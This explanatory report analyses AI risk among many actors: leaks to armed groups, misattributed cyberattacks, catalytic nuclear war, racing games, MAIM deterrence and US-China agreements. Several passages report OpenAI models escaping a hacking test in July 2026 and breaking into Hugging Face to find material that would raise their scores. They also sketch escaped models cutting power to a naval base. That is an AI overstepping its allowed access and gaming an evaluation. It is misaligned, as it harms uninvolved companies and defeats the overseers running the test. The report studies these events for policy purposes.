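Actors who share a weakness tend to fail together. If ten developers each had a 1% chance of causing a disaster and failed independently, the chance of at least one disaster would be 9.6%. If they all relied on the same faulty safety test and always failed at the same time, that chance would fall to 1%, but there would be ten disasters at once.

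One actor can also make others more dangerous. Suppose a hundred armed groups each have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe in the next decade, so the chance that at least one does is about 1%. A company has a 5% chance of leaking a model that would raise each group's chance to 1%. A leak would raise the combined chance to about 63%. The overall risk is therefore 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 63%, or about 4.1%. Roughly three-quarters of that risk comes from the possibility of a leak, although the company would never attack anyone. Halving the chance of a leak would reduce the risk about as much as eliminating half of the armed groups, and would probably be easier.

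One company's release of an AI model can make a later release by another company matter less. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss-120b model in August 2025, it tested the model on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot already did about as well, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A company in this position can correctly argue that its release adds little to what attackers already have. But if every company makes this argument about a slightly better model, the small improvements can add up to a large gain for armed groups.

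### From companies to armed groups

Withholding a model delays only people who cannot get something similar another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this with illustrative waiting times. In this model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, take an average of 1.05 years to steal, copy or otherwise obtain a substitute, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, 39% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would still be waiting, so an immediate release would benefit those shares of each group.

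An armed group with little money or skill might never obtain a powerful AI model unless a company published one. Releasing such a model would therefore give these groups almost its full benefit, while a major intelligence service might gain little.

A leak is usually worse than a deliberate release. A company that plans to release a model can first remove dangerous material from the training data, and a public release lets defenders use the model too. After a theft, the thieves and their customers may be the only outsiders who have it.

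### From states to militias

A state can supply a militia with model weights, chips, trained operators and a refuge from foreign police. In return, the militia can attack the state's enemies while the state denies responsibility. If a sponsor expected retaliation to harm it ten times as much as an attack benefited it, sponsorship would be worthwhile only if its chance of being identified was below 10%. AI that makes attackers harder to identify therefore makes sponsorship more attractive.

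No state is publicly known to have given a militia a nuclear or biological weapon. Sponsors have good reason to hold back, since a militia might use the weapon at the wrong time or turn on its sponsor. They may be less careful with AI because it has many ordinary uses. A militia that received a model for guiding drones could also ask it about viruses, and the sponsor could not take the copy back.

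The damage could also spread well beyond the intended target. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin imagines a hacker collective, backed by a rogue state, that releases an adaptive computer virus against an enemy's financial system. The virus spreads through AI systems worldwide, and tens of millions of people lose access to their money and essential services. The scenario is speculative, but real computer viruses have spread far beyond their targets. In 2017 the NotPetya virus, which Western governments attributed to Russian military intelligence, started in Ukraine and disrupted companies around the world, including some in Russia.

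Criminals and armed groups can learn from states that don't sponsor them. Anthropic reports that free software such as PentAGI, which anyone can download, now reproduces much of the method behind the suspected Chinese state campaign it disclosed in November 2025.

### From rival states to hurried companies

A government that believes it is in a race can reward companies for speed and drop suppliers that insist on limits. When the Pentagon banned Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal within hours. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they will lose contracts if they insist on limits.

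When two governments compete over AI, companies can push one another to move faster. AI Safety Fundamentals points out that a developer may cut corners to beat a rival because it believes its own system would be less dangerous. If both companies also spend less time on security, their models become easier to steal, and the governments' rivalry ends up helping armed groups that neither government supports.

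### From terrorists to stronger states

Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The US government later relied on it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans who were not suspected of anything. The public learned of the programme in 2013, and Congress ended it in 2015.

An attack that used AI could lead governments to demand access to chatbot conversations, cameras and payments. Martin warns of mission creep, in which surveillance that begins as a necessary defence against terrorists gradually extends to everyone else. An attack that killed a few hundred people might contribute to an existential catastrophe if the government's response led to permanent repression.

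This result is unusual. American courts, journalists and legislators eventually restricted the phone records programme. Martin considers a permanent totalitarian state less plausible than a catastrophic war. The danger is greatest in countries where nobody can force the government to give up emergency powers.

### Blaming the wrong actor

Anthropic now considers the sophistication of a cyberattack an unreliable sign of who is behind it. Investigators used to treat a skilful attack as evidence that a state was responsible. But Anthropic found that a politically motivated hacker with stolen access keys, several criminals and a state spy had each run campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have needed large, skilled teams.

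Suppose states carry out 20% of serious attacks. If 90% of state attacks look sophisticated and only 5% of other attacks do, there is an 82% chance that a state carried out any given sophisticated attack. If AI raises the share of other attacks that look sophisticated from 5% to 60%, that chance falls to 27%. An investigator who still relied on the old pattern would be fairly confident in blaming states for sophisticated attacks, but would be wrong about 73% of the time.

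Attackers can also plant false clues, and AI can produce them in large numbers. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) adds that the AI systems investigators use may invent evidence by mistake.

Even the organisation responsible for an AI attack may not know that its own models carried it out. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find material that would help them score higher. On 16 July Hugging Face announced the attack and said it had told the police, but it did not know whose AI was responsible. According to the timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask about the attack. OpenAI did not realise until 20 July that its own models were responsible. It made this public the next day,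 although no law required it to, as Booth (2026) points out in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*.

A government that blames the wrong actor may choose a harmful response. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times with different players, who acted as the US president's senior security advisers during a huge cyberattack. They wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. About a week later in the scenario, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible.

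*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that in similar European exercises, governments depended on whatever information the developer chose to share. A developer that feared lawsuits might share very little, just when its government most needed to know whether an attack was an accident.

### How a mistake could start a war

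During the Cold War, strategists worried that a small nuclear power might deliberately set off a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. They called this catalytic nuclear war, and it never happened. Johnson (2021), in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, argues that it is becoming easier for a third party, including an armed group, to provoke such a war than to get its own nuclear weapon. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* gives an example in which an armed group attacks two nuclear rivals and makes each believe the other is responsible.

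False information has already reached senior officials in a nuclear state. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and Pakistan's defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan had them too. The incident went no further, but India and Pakistan came much closer to war in 2019. After a militant group based in Pakistan killed 40 Indian police officers in Kashmir, India bombed a site in Pakistan and Pakistan shot down an Indian aircraft.

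Suppose that, in a similar crisis, a militia in Pakistan uses a downloaded model to break into the network that connects India's air defence radars:

1. The radars go blank. The militia wanted only to embarrass the Indian army.
2. Investigators trace the attack to servers in Pakistan and conclude from its quality that the Pakistani army is responsible.
3. Indian commanders fear that the blackout is the start of a larger attack, and move their missiles so that they will survive it.
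4. Pakistan's generals know nothing about the militia's operation. They see the missiles moving and think India is about to strike.
5. Each government now has a reason to fire first, although neither wanted a war.

A militia's AI agents might attack a target the militia did not choose. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, suggests in Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* that a group using a weaker model could lose control of its AI agents, which might then attack a country's water or food supply.

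A company's escaped test model could start a similar sequence. For example, an American model might break out of a test during a confrontation over Taiwan and cut off electricity to a Chinese naval base. Chinese investigators would correctly trace the attack to an American data centre. American officials would sincerely deny responsibility, because the company would not yet have realised that its model did it. When the company worked this out four days later, its admission would look like a cover story. A channel for the two governments to report incidents to each other would help only if the company had told its own government in time.

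Several things have to go wrong before such an incident becomes a nuclear war. If, to use invented numbers, there were a 30% chance of blaming the wrong state, a 20% chance that this led to military retaliation, and a 5% chance that the fighting became nuclear, the risk of nuclear war would be 0.3% per incident, or about 3% over ten incidents. Halving any one of the three probabilities would halve the risk from each incident, so persuading leaders to wait could help as much as better investigation of who was responsible.

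Some evidence suggests that leaders would wait. In war games described in a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), players responded more slowly and tentatively when they were less sure a government was behind an attack. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders are very unlikely to let AI make nuclear decisions, and that armed forces are not adopting it for that purpose.

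These are good reasons to think most misattributed attacks would not lead to war. But people make every important decision in both examples, so keeping AI out of launch decisions would not prevent either one. Leaders can wait after an attack on a bank, but if they think an enemy is disabling their radars, they may believe they have only minutes to act. Attacks on warning systems are therefore especially dangerous, even if they do little lasting damage.

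### When more actors make the world safer

Spreading AI widely also creates more defenders. When Hugging Face tried to investigate the July attack with leading hosted models, the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on its own computers. This let it analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

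A defender that depends on one AI supplier has a single point of failure. In mid-2026 an American export-control order required Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that this effectively disabled the models for every customer. The order would not have affected a defender using an open-weight model.

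Whether extra defenders outweigh extra attackers depends partly on whether the defenders notice different things. Suppose each developer has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. In the third column of the table, every other developer has an independent 20% chance of stopping it. In the last column, the other developers use the same methods, so there is a 20% chance that they all notice the danger and an 80% chance that they all miss it.

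| Developers | Nobody can stop another's disaster | Others defend independently | Others share the same blind spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 1.3% | 7.7% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 0.3% | 14.8% |

When defenders are independent of one another, five developers are more dangerous than one, but twenty are safer. Each extra developer adds to the danger if the defenders share blind spots.

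Defenders must also act before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that maintain critical software, and in June it added another 150. Commey gives a formula for estimating whether such a head start works. With Commey's illustrative speeds, a chosen defender has about a 42% chance of putting protection in place during a three-month head start before attackers obtain a substitute, and about a 70% chance with a year. If attackers are much faster and defenders slower, a year gives only an 11% chance.

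Commey also compares release policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards is best in 44% of them, giving defenders a head start in 31%, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18%, and publishing it with minimal restrictions in 7%. These percentages are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. When misuse by low-skilled attackers is in the lowest quarter of its range, keeping control is best in only 2.5% of cases, compared with 38% in the highest quarter.

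The case for more actors is strongest in cybersecurity, where one defender can find a flaw and share the repair with everyone. It is also strong for guarding against an AI-enabled coup, because a rival developer with an equally good model might expose or resist the plot. The case is much weaker for engineered pandemics, which a single attacker could start. A thousand laboratories with excellent AI might design a vaccine quickly, but factories would still have to make billions of doses while the disease spread.

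## Who would be harmed, and whether shared danger leads to cooperation

Most actors would be worse off after an AI catastrophe, but some might expect to gain from certain kinds.

| | Loss of control | Engineered pandemic | Great-power war | Permanent seizure of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese leaders | Lose | Lose | Lose, though either might expect to win | Whoever seizes power wins |
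| Leaders of Russia, Iran and North Korea | Lose | Lose, with weaker defences | Might gain if they could stay out of it | Lose |
| Large technology companies | Lose | Lose | Lose sites and customers, but sell more to armies | A company whose AI made it possible might share power |
| Armed groups that hold territory | Lose | Lose | Might gain if a government collapsed | Lose |
| Apocalyptic groups | Might welcome it | Might expect to survive | Might welcome it | Lose |
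| Ordinary people | Lose | Lose | Lose | Lose |

Loss of control is the most evenly shared danger. If no one could control AI systems any longer, the country that built them would have no advantage over its rivals. Smaller incidents could harm countries less equally, since an escaped system might shut down one country's power stations but not another's.

A pandemic would also cross borders, but some countries would cope better than others. Suppose an engineered disease killed 1% of people in a country that could make vaccines quickly and 4% in a rival that could not. Despite its own losses, the first country's government might think it had gained if it cared mainly about its position relative to the rival.

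Leaders have often started wars that they wrongly expected to win. Nuclear weapons make that mistake harder. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but the declaration does not mention AI.

A permanent seizure of power is the only one of the four that necessarily has a winner. The winner would be a small group, not a country, and their fellow citizens would lose their freedom along with everyone else. Asking only whether "America" or "China" would gain is therefore misleading. Leaders are also less exposed than their citizens to slow dangers. Xi, Putin and Trump are all over 70, so a disaster in 2060 would be unlikely to affect any of them personally.

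### Does everyone have a reason to cooperate?

The hopeful argument is that everyone would lose, so everyone has reason to cooperate. It needs five premises:

1. AI could cause a catastrophe that would harm every actor.
2. Every actor believes this.
3. Every actor considers the catastrophe worse than losing to its rivals.
4. Cooperation would make the catastrophe much less likely.
5. Each actor can trust the others to keep their promises, or can check that they do.

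An uncontrollable superintelligence would satisfy the first premise, but it is less clear that leaders believe in the danger. A leader can accept that a catastrophe would be terrible and still think it too unlikely to justify slowing down. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that extinction would devastate both the United States and China but disagreed about how likely it was. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". When he met Xi in Shenzhen two months later, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

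Some leaders might also prefer a risk of catastrophe to certain defeat, and apocalyptic groups do not fear catastrophe. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a disaster, but that bold joint action is very difficult because they value AI for competition.

More than 80% of the AI computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the two countries, so an agreement between their governments to limit frontier training would cover most of the projects that matter. It would do much less about models that people have already downloaded.

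Even if all five premises are true, each actor might prefer to leave restraint to the others. Analysts can use game theory to identify when this temptation is strong enough to prevent cooperation.

### Three games

Suppose two states each choose whether to hold back or race to build superintelligence. Each values winning alone at 10, both holding back at 8, both racing without a disaster at 6, losing to its rival at 4, and a disaster at 0. Only the chance of disaster changes between tables. Each table gives one state's average payoffs, and the other state's payoffs mirror them.

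If a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and two racers have a 20% chance, the result is a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 8 | 3.6 |
| State races | 9 | 4.8 |

Racing is better whatever the rival does, so both states race and get 4.8, although both could have had 8.

If the chances are 30% and 40%, the states are in an assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The second name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but each is tempted to leave and catch a hare. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma has the same form.

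| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 8 | 2.8 |
| State races | 7 | 3.6 |

Each state now wants to do what its rival does, whether that is racing or holding back. Holding back is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same.

In the third case, a lone racer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, but two racers hurry so much that the chance is 60%. This game is called chicken, after a contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

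| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 8 | 3.6 |
| State races | 9 | 2.4 |

In Chicken, each state does better by racing if its rival will give way, and by giving way if its rival will race. Racing is the better choice for a state that thinks its rival is less than 45% likely to race. A state therefore gains by appearing unable to stop, for instance by publicly promising to win or by spending so much on data centres that stopping would ruin its companies. If both states do this, they may both race towards a disaster that each expected the other to prevent.

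### How beliefs change the game

The states in these tables want the same things in every case, and they play different games only because their beliefs about the danger differ.

With these payoffs, a state stops wanting to race alone once it thinks a lone racer has more than a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it also thinks two racers would be extremely dangerous, with for example a 30% chance of disaster from one racer and 60% from two, it does better to hold back whatever its rival does, so shared danger leads to cooperation even without trust.

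Two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose Washington believes the chances of disaster are 10% and 20%, while Beijing believes they are 30% and 40%. By its own estimates, Washington is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races. Beijing would hold back if it trusted Washington to do the same, but it can see that Washington will race, so it races too. The shared danger does not lead them to cooperate because only Beijing believes it is serious enough to justify holding back.

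Sharing evidence about dangerous models could therefore achieve more than promising to be careful. But each government would have a reason to exaggerate the danger to slow its rival, so the other side would need to be able to test the evidence for itself. Evidence could also make matters worse by turning a prisoner's dilemma into a game of chicken, if it convinced both governments that rushing was the main danger and that a lone winner would be fairly safe.

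The United States and China can most easily cooperate on dangers that neither could hope to use against the other. Neither would gain, for example, if terrorists made a contagious weapon. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested that future talks could cover the spread of biological and cyber weapons capabilities to non-state actors, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026). Cooperation could still hurt China more than the United States, because the most useful step might be to keep the weights of dangerous models private, which would interfere with China's plan to spread its open models around the world.

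### Threatening to sabotage a rival

If states can't trust one another to hold back, they might use threats instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being attacked first.

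Under MAIM, a state that tries to dominate the world with AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They could begin by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its computers and power supply, and eventually bomb its data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the major powers are already roughly in this position, because AI projects are easy to damage. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear what would provoke each kind of attack, and to build data centres far from cities so that attacks would kill fewer people.

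A simple calculation shows how reliable the threat must be. Let G be what a state would gain from dominance, K what it would lose if its rivals sabotaged the project, and s the probability that they succeed. The state should give up the attempt when sK is greater than (1 − s)G, which simplifies to

s > G/(G + K).

If a state values dominance at 100 and would lose 20 from sabotage, mostly in ruined equipment, the threat of sabotage deters it from seeking dominance only if the sabotage would succeed more than 83% of the time. If the state would instead lose 1,000 from nuclear retaliation, a likelihood of about 9% would be enough to deter it.

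Sabotage succeeds only if the rival notices the project in time, decides to act and then manages to stop it. If the chances of these are 70%, 80% and 60%, sabotage has about a 34% chance of success, far below the 83% needed to deter the state. In this example, MAIM works only if sabotage might also start a war. If successful sabotage carried a 20% chance of a war that cost the state 1,000, K would rise from 20 to 220, and a 31% chance of success would be enough to deter it.

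**Detection** is a serious difficulty. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments might watch the wrong signs. They can count data centres and chips, but satellites may not detect a better training method. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to MAIM's critics that a superintelligence project would be very hard to hide, partly because foreign spies could watch or recruit its many employees. This is a convincing reason to think rivals would discover the project, but a weaker reason to think they would know how far it had progressed. OpenAI took days to realise that its own models had broken into another company, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the developer.

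The **threshold** for an attack is also hard to choose. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and the same training run might produce a better office assistant or a decisive weapon. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest treating fully automated AI research as the line, because a system that improves itself could suddenly pull ahead. But automation is gradual too, and AI already seems to be speeding up research at Anthropic. If a government needed four months to confirm that a rival had crossed the line and prepare an attack, AI time horizons could more than double in the meantime. An earlier threshold would leave more time, but the government might then attack an ordinary commercial project.

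Critics of MAIM worry about **escalation** because a country could treat an attack on its data centres as the start of a war. This is especially likely if the data centres also run military systems, as Amazon's do. MAIM's defenders reply that states can start with small, secret attacks, and that letting a rival dominate the world could be worse than the risk of escalation. But secret sabotage does little to deter anyone, because a developer whose training run fails may blame a software error and try again.

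MAIM may still describe how frightened governments would behave, whether or not they adopted it as a policy. If so, they would have good reason to agree on thresholds in advance, but little reason to depend on MAIM, because the threat is least reliable when progress is fastest.

### Companies and people with nothing to lose

Deterrence works on an actor that has something to lose and can understand the threat and comply with it. Governments usually meet these conditions. A company can lose its data centres, but its losses are limited to what it owns, and it may expect its government to defend it. A foreign threat against an American developer is therefore in effect a threat against the United States. If the US government takes the threat seriously, it can order the company to stop, which is safer and less destructive than risking a missile strike.

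Companies also can't lawfully threaten one another with sabotage. The law can punish their managers, but a fine may do little to deter a company that expects to go bankrupt if it falls behind. An attack on a data centre would also hurt customers who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The Iranian strikes on Amazon data centres, for example, disrupted banking in the Gulf.

An apocalyptic group is even harder to deter. It may want the catastrophe, and its enemies cannot retaliate if they don't know where the group is. Bombing a data centre would not delete a model that the group had already downloaded onto 18 chips. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore propose keeping advanced chips and dangerous model weights away from terrorists instead.

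### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have made several agreements about AI since 2024, but have published few details of how any of them would work.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the United States and China held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington and agreed to make the dialogue permanent and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents.

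The two governments described this agreement differently. According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange "by November 2026" and a channel for "SI incidents". It said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), refers to an "AI Dialogue", an exchange "in November 2026" and "AI incidents".

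The difference may be harmless, since Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use the term only for systems that do not exist yet. If officials later disagreed about whether they had to report an incident, one side could argue that the channel covered only those systems.

Neither the United States nor China has publicly defined an "incident". It is also unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Before the summit, the United States proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts might not have covered the escape of OpenAI's models in July, because the models attacked an American company. A similar escape could reach a Chinese network next time, and an alert at that point might come too late to prevent a misunderstanding.

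Public statements also do not explain who will staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) describes the channel as little more than an open line between Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who both deal mainly with economic policy. Yang would prefer an early-warning system like those for infectious diseases to one modelled on the Cold War hotline, because AI models spread through ordinary markets, while nuclear weapons belong to a few governments and stay in known places.

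Yang is right about open models and criminals, but a hotline would still be useful in a military crisis. If an escaped American model cut off power to a Chinese naval base, Chinese leaders would need a quick and believable explanation from Washington. The two countries' armed forces also agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which may be more useful in such a case than a hotline between economic officials.

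It is unclear whether the dialogue's November exchange took place. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. A week earlier, Bessent had said that the Shenzhen talks would include ways of testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The governments may therefore count the leaders' meeting as the exchange, but accounts of the summit do not describe a separate session of officials or any exchange of test results. The leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

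In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke of "major military actions". The second version is much weaker, since a drone that chose and killed one soldier by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. "Involved" could also mean very little if an officer had only seconds to approve each target. Neither government has explained how the rule will work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

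The two countries competed throughout these talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Bessent insisted that the rivalry would not affect the military agreement. His claim is plausible for a rule that requires neither side to give up much, but an agreement to slow development would affect the rivalry directly. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

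### How to check an agreement

Inspectors can't easily verify a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons. Even if they watched an officer authorise a missile test, the government could later install software that replaced the officer. Limits on training AI models are easier to check because training a frontier model takes so many chips.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Akash Wasil and colleagues, 2024) reviews ways to check whether states are keeping such agreements. A government can look for undeclared data centres on its own, using satellite images, electricity data, customs records and whistleblower reports. With the other side's permission, it can send inspectors to data centres and chip factories. Chips could also report their location or how they are being used, although a state might be able to tamper with them.

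Yonadav Shavit described a more detailed system in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training, and their owners would keep records of each training run. Inspectors would choose chips at random and check that the saved weights matched the records. They would also need to track who owned the chips, so that nobody could build a secret stockpile.

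Randomly checking a small number of chips can expose cheating. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 5% of them for a forbidden training run. If each check reliably reveals how a chip has been used, checking 60 chips gives a 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%, chance of finding at least one used in the run. If the run uses only 0.5% of the chips, the chance falls to 26%. The checks would miss any chips the country never declared, and smugglers may have brought more than 100,000 chips into China in 2024.

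Even imperfect inspections can change what states do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, racing in secret while the rival holds back is worth 9, compared with 8 for keeping the agreement. If both states race once cheating is discovered, the cheater gets 4.8. Cheating therefore has a lower expected value than keeping the agreement when the chance of getting caught in time is above 24%. But if a state valued winning alone at 20 instead of 10, inspectors would have to catch it at least 76% of the time to deter it. Verification is therefore most difficult when governments think AI could make one of them dominant.

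Politics may be a bigger obstacle than technology. According to Stan, Trump's science adviser, Kratsios, wrote that talks with China must not "drift toward global governance". China has not offered to admit inspectors. Each government would also worry that inspectors might steal its companies' methods.

Another difficulty is that countries that are behind may not accept limits that keep them behind. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Trump wants a new treaty that includes China, but China has little reason to accept limits because it has just over 600 warheads while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). An AI agreement freezing each country's computing power would create the same problem, since Chinese companies own only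 about 5% of the world's AI chips. A limit on the size of any single training run would be easier for China to accept, because it would restrict the leading country first.

### Russia and the companies

Russia is not part of the US-Chinese AI dialogue, but Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for their declaration on nuclear war, which promised talks on reducing nuclear risks. The leaders set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

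Russia's absence hardly matters for limits on frontier training, because Russia can't do such training, but it is a serious problem for nuclear weapons. If the United States and China kept AI out of launch decisions and Russia did not, a software error could still cause Russia, which has the largest nuclear arsenal, to fire. The planned nuclear talks would be a good place to ask Russia for the promise Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

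Companies take part in the diplomacy but are not bound by it. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, and several technology executives attended the White House dinner for Xi the next day. ABC News reports that OpenAI had called for secure channels through which governments and infrastructure operators could share warnings. Sam Altman had slowed OpenAI's AI development that month, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Neither he nor Anthropic's Dario Amodei has signed an agreement that a government or competitor could enforce, so both can change their minds at any time.

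The incident channel will depend on these companies, since they will usually be the first to learn that a model has escaped. Without negotiating with the other, each government could require its own developers to report serious incidents within hours, which would improve its chances of hearing in time.
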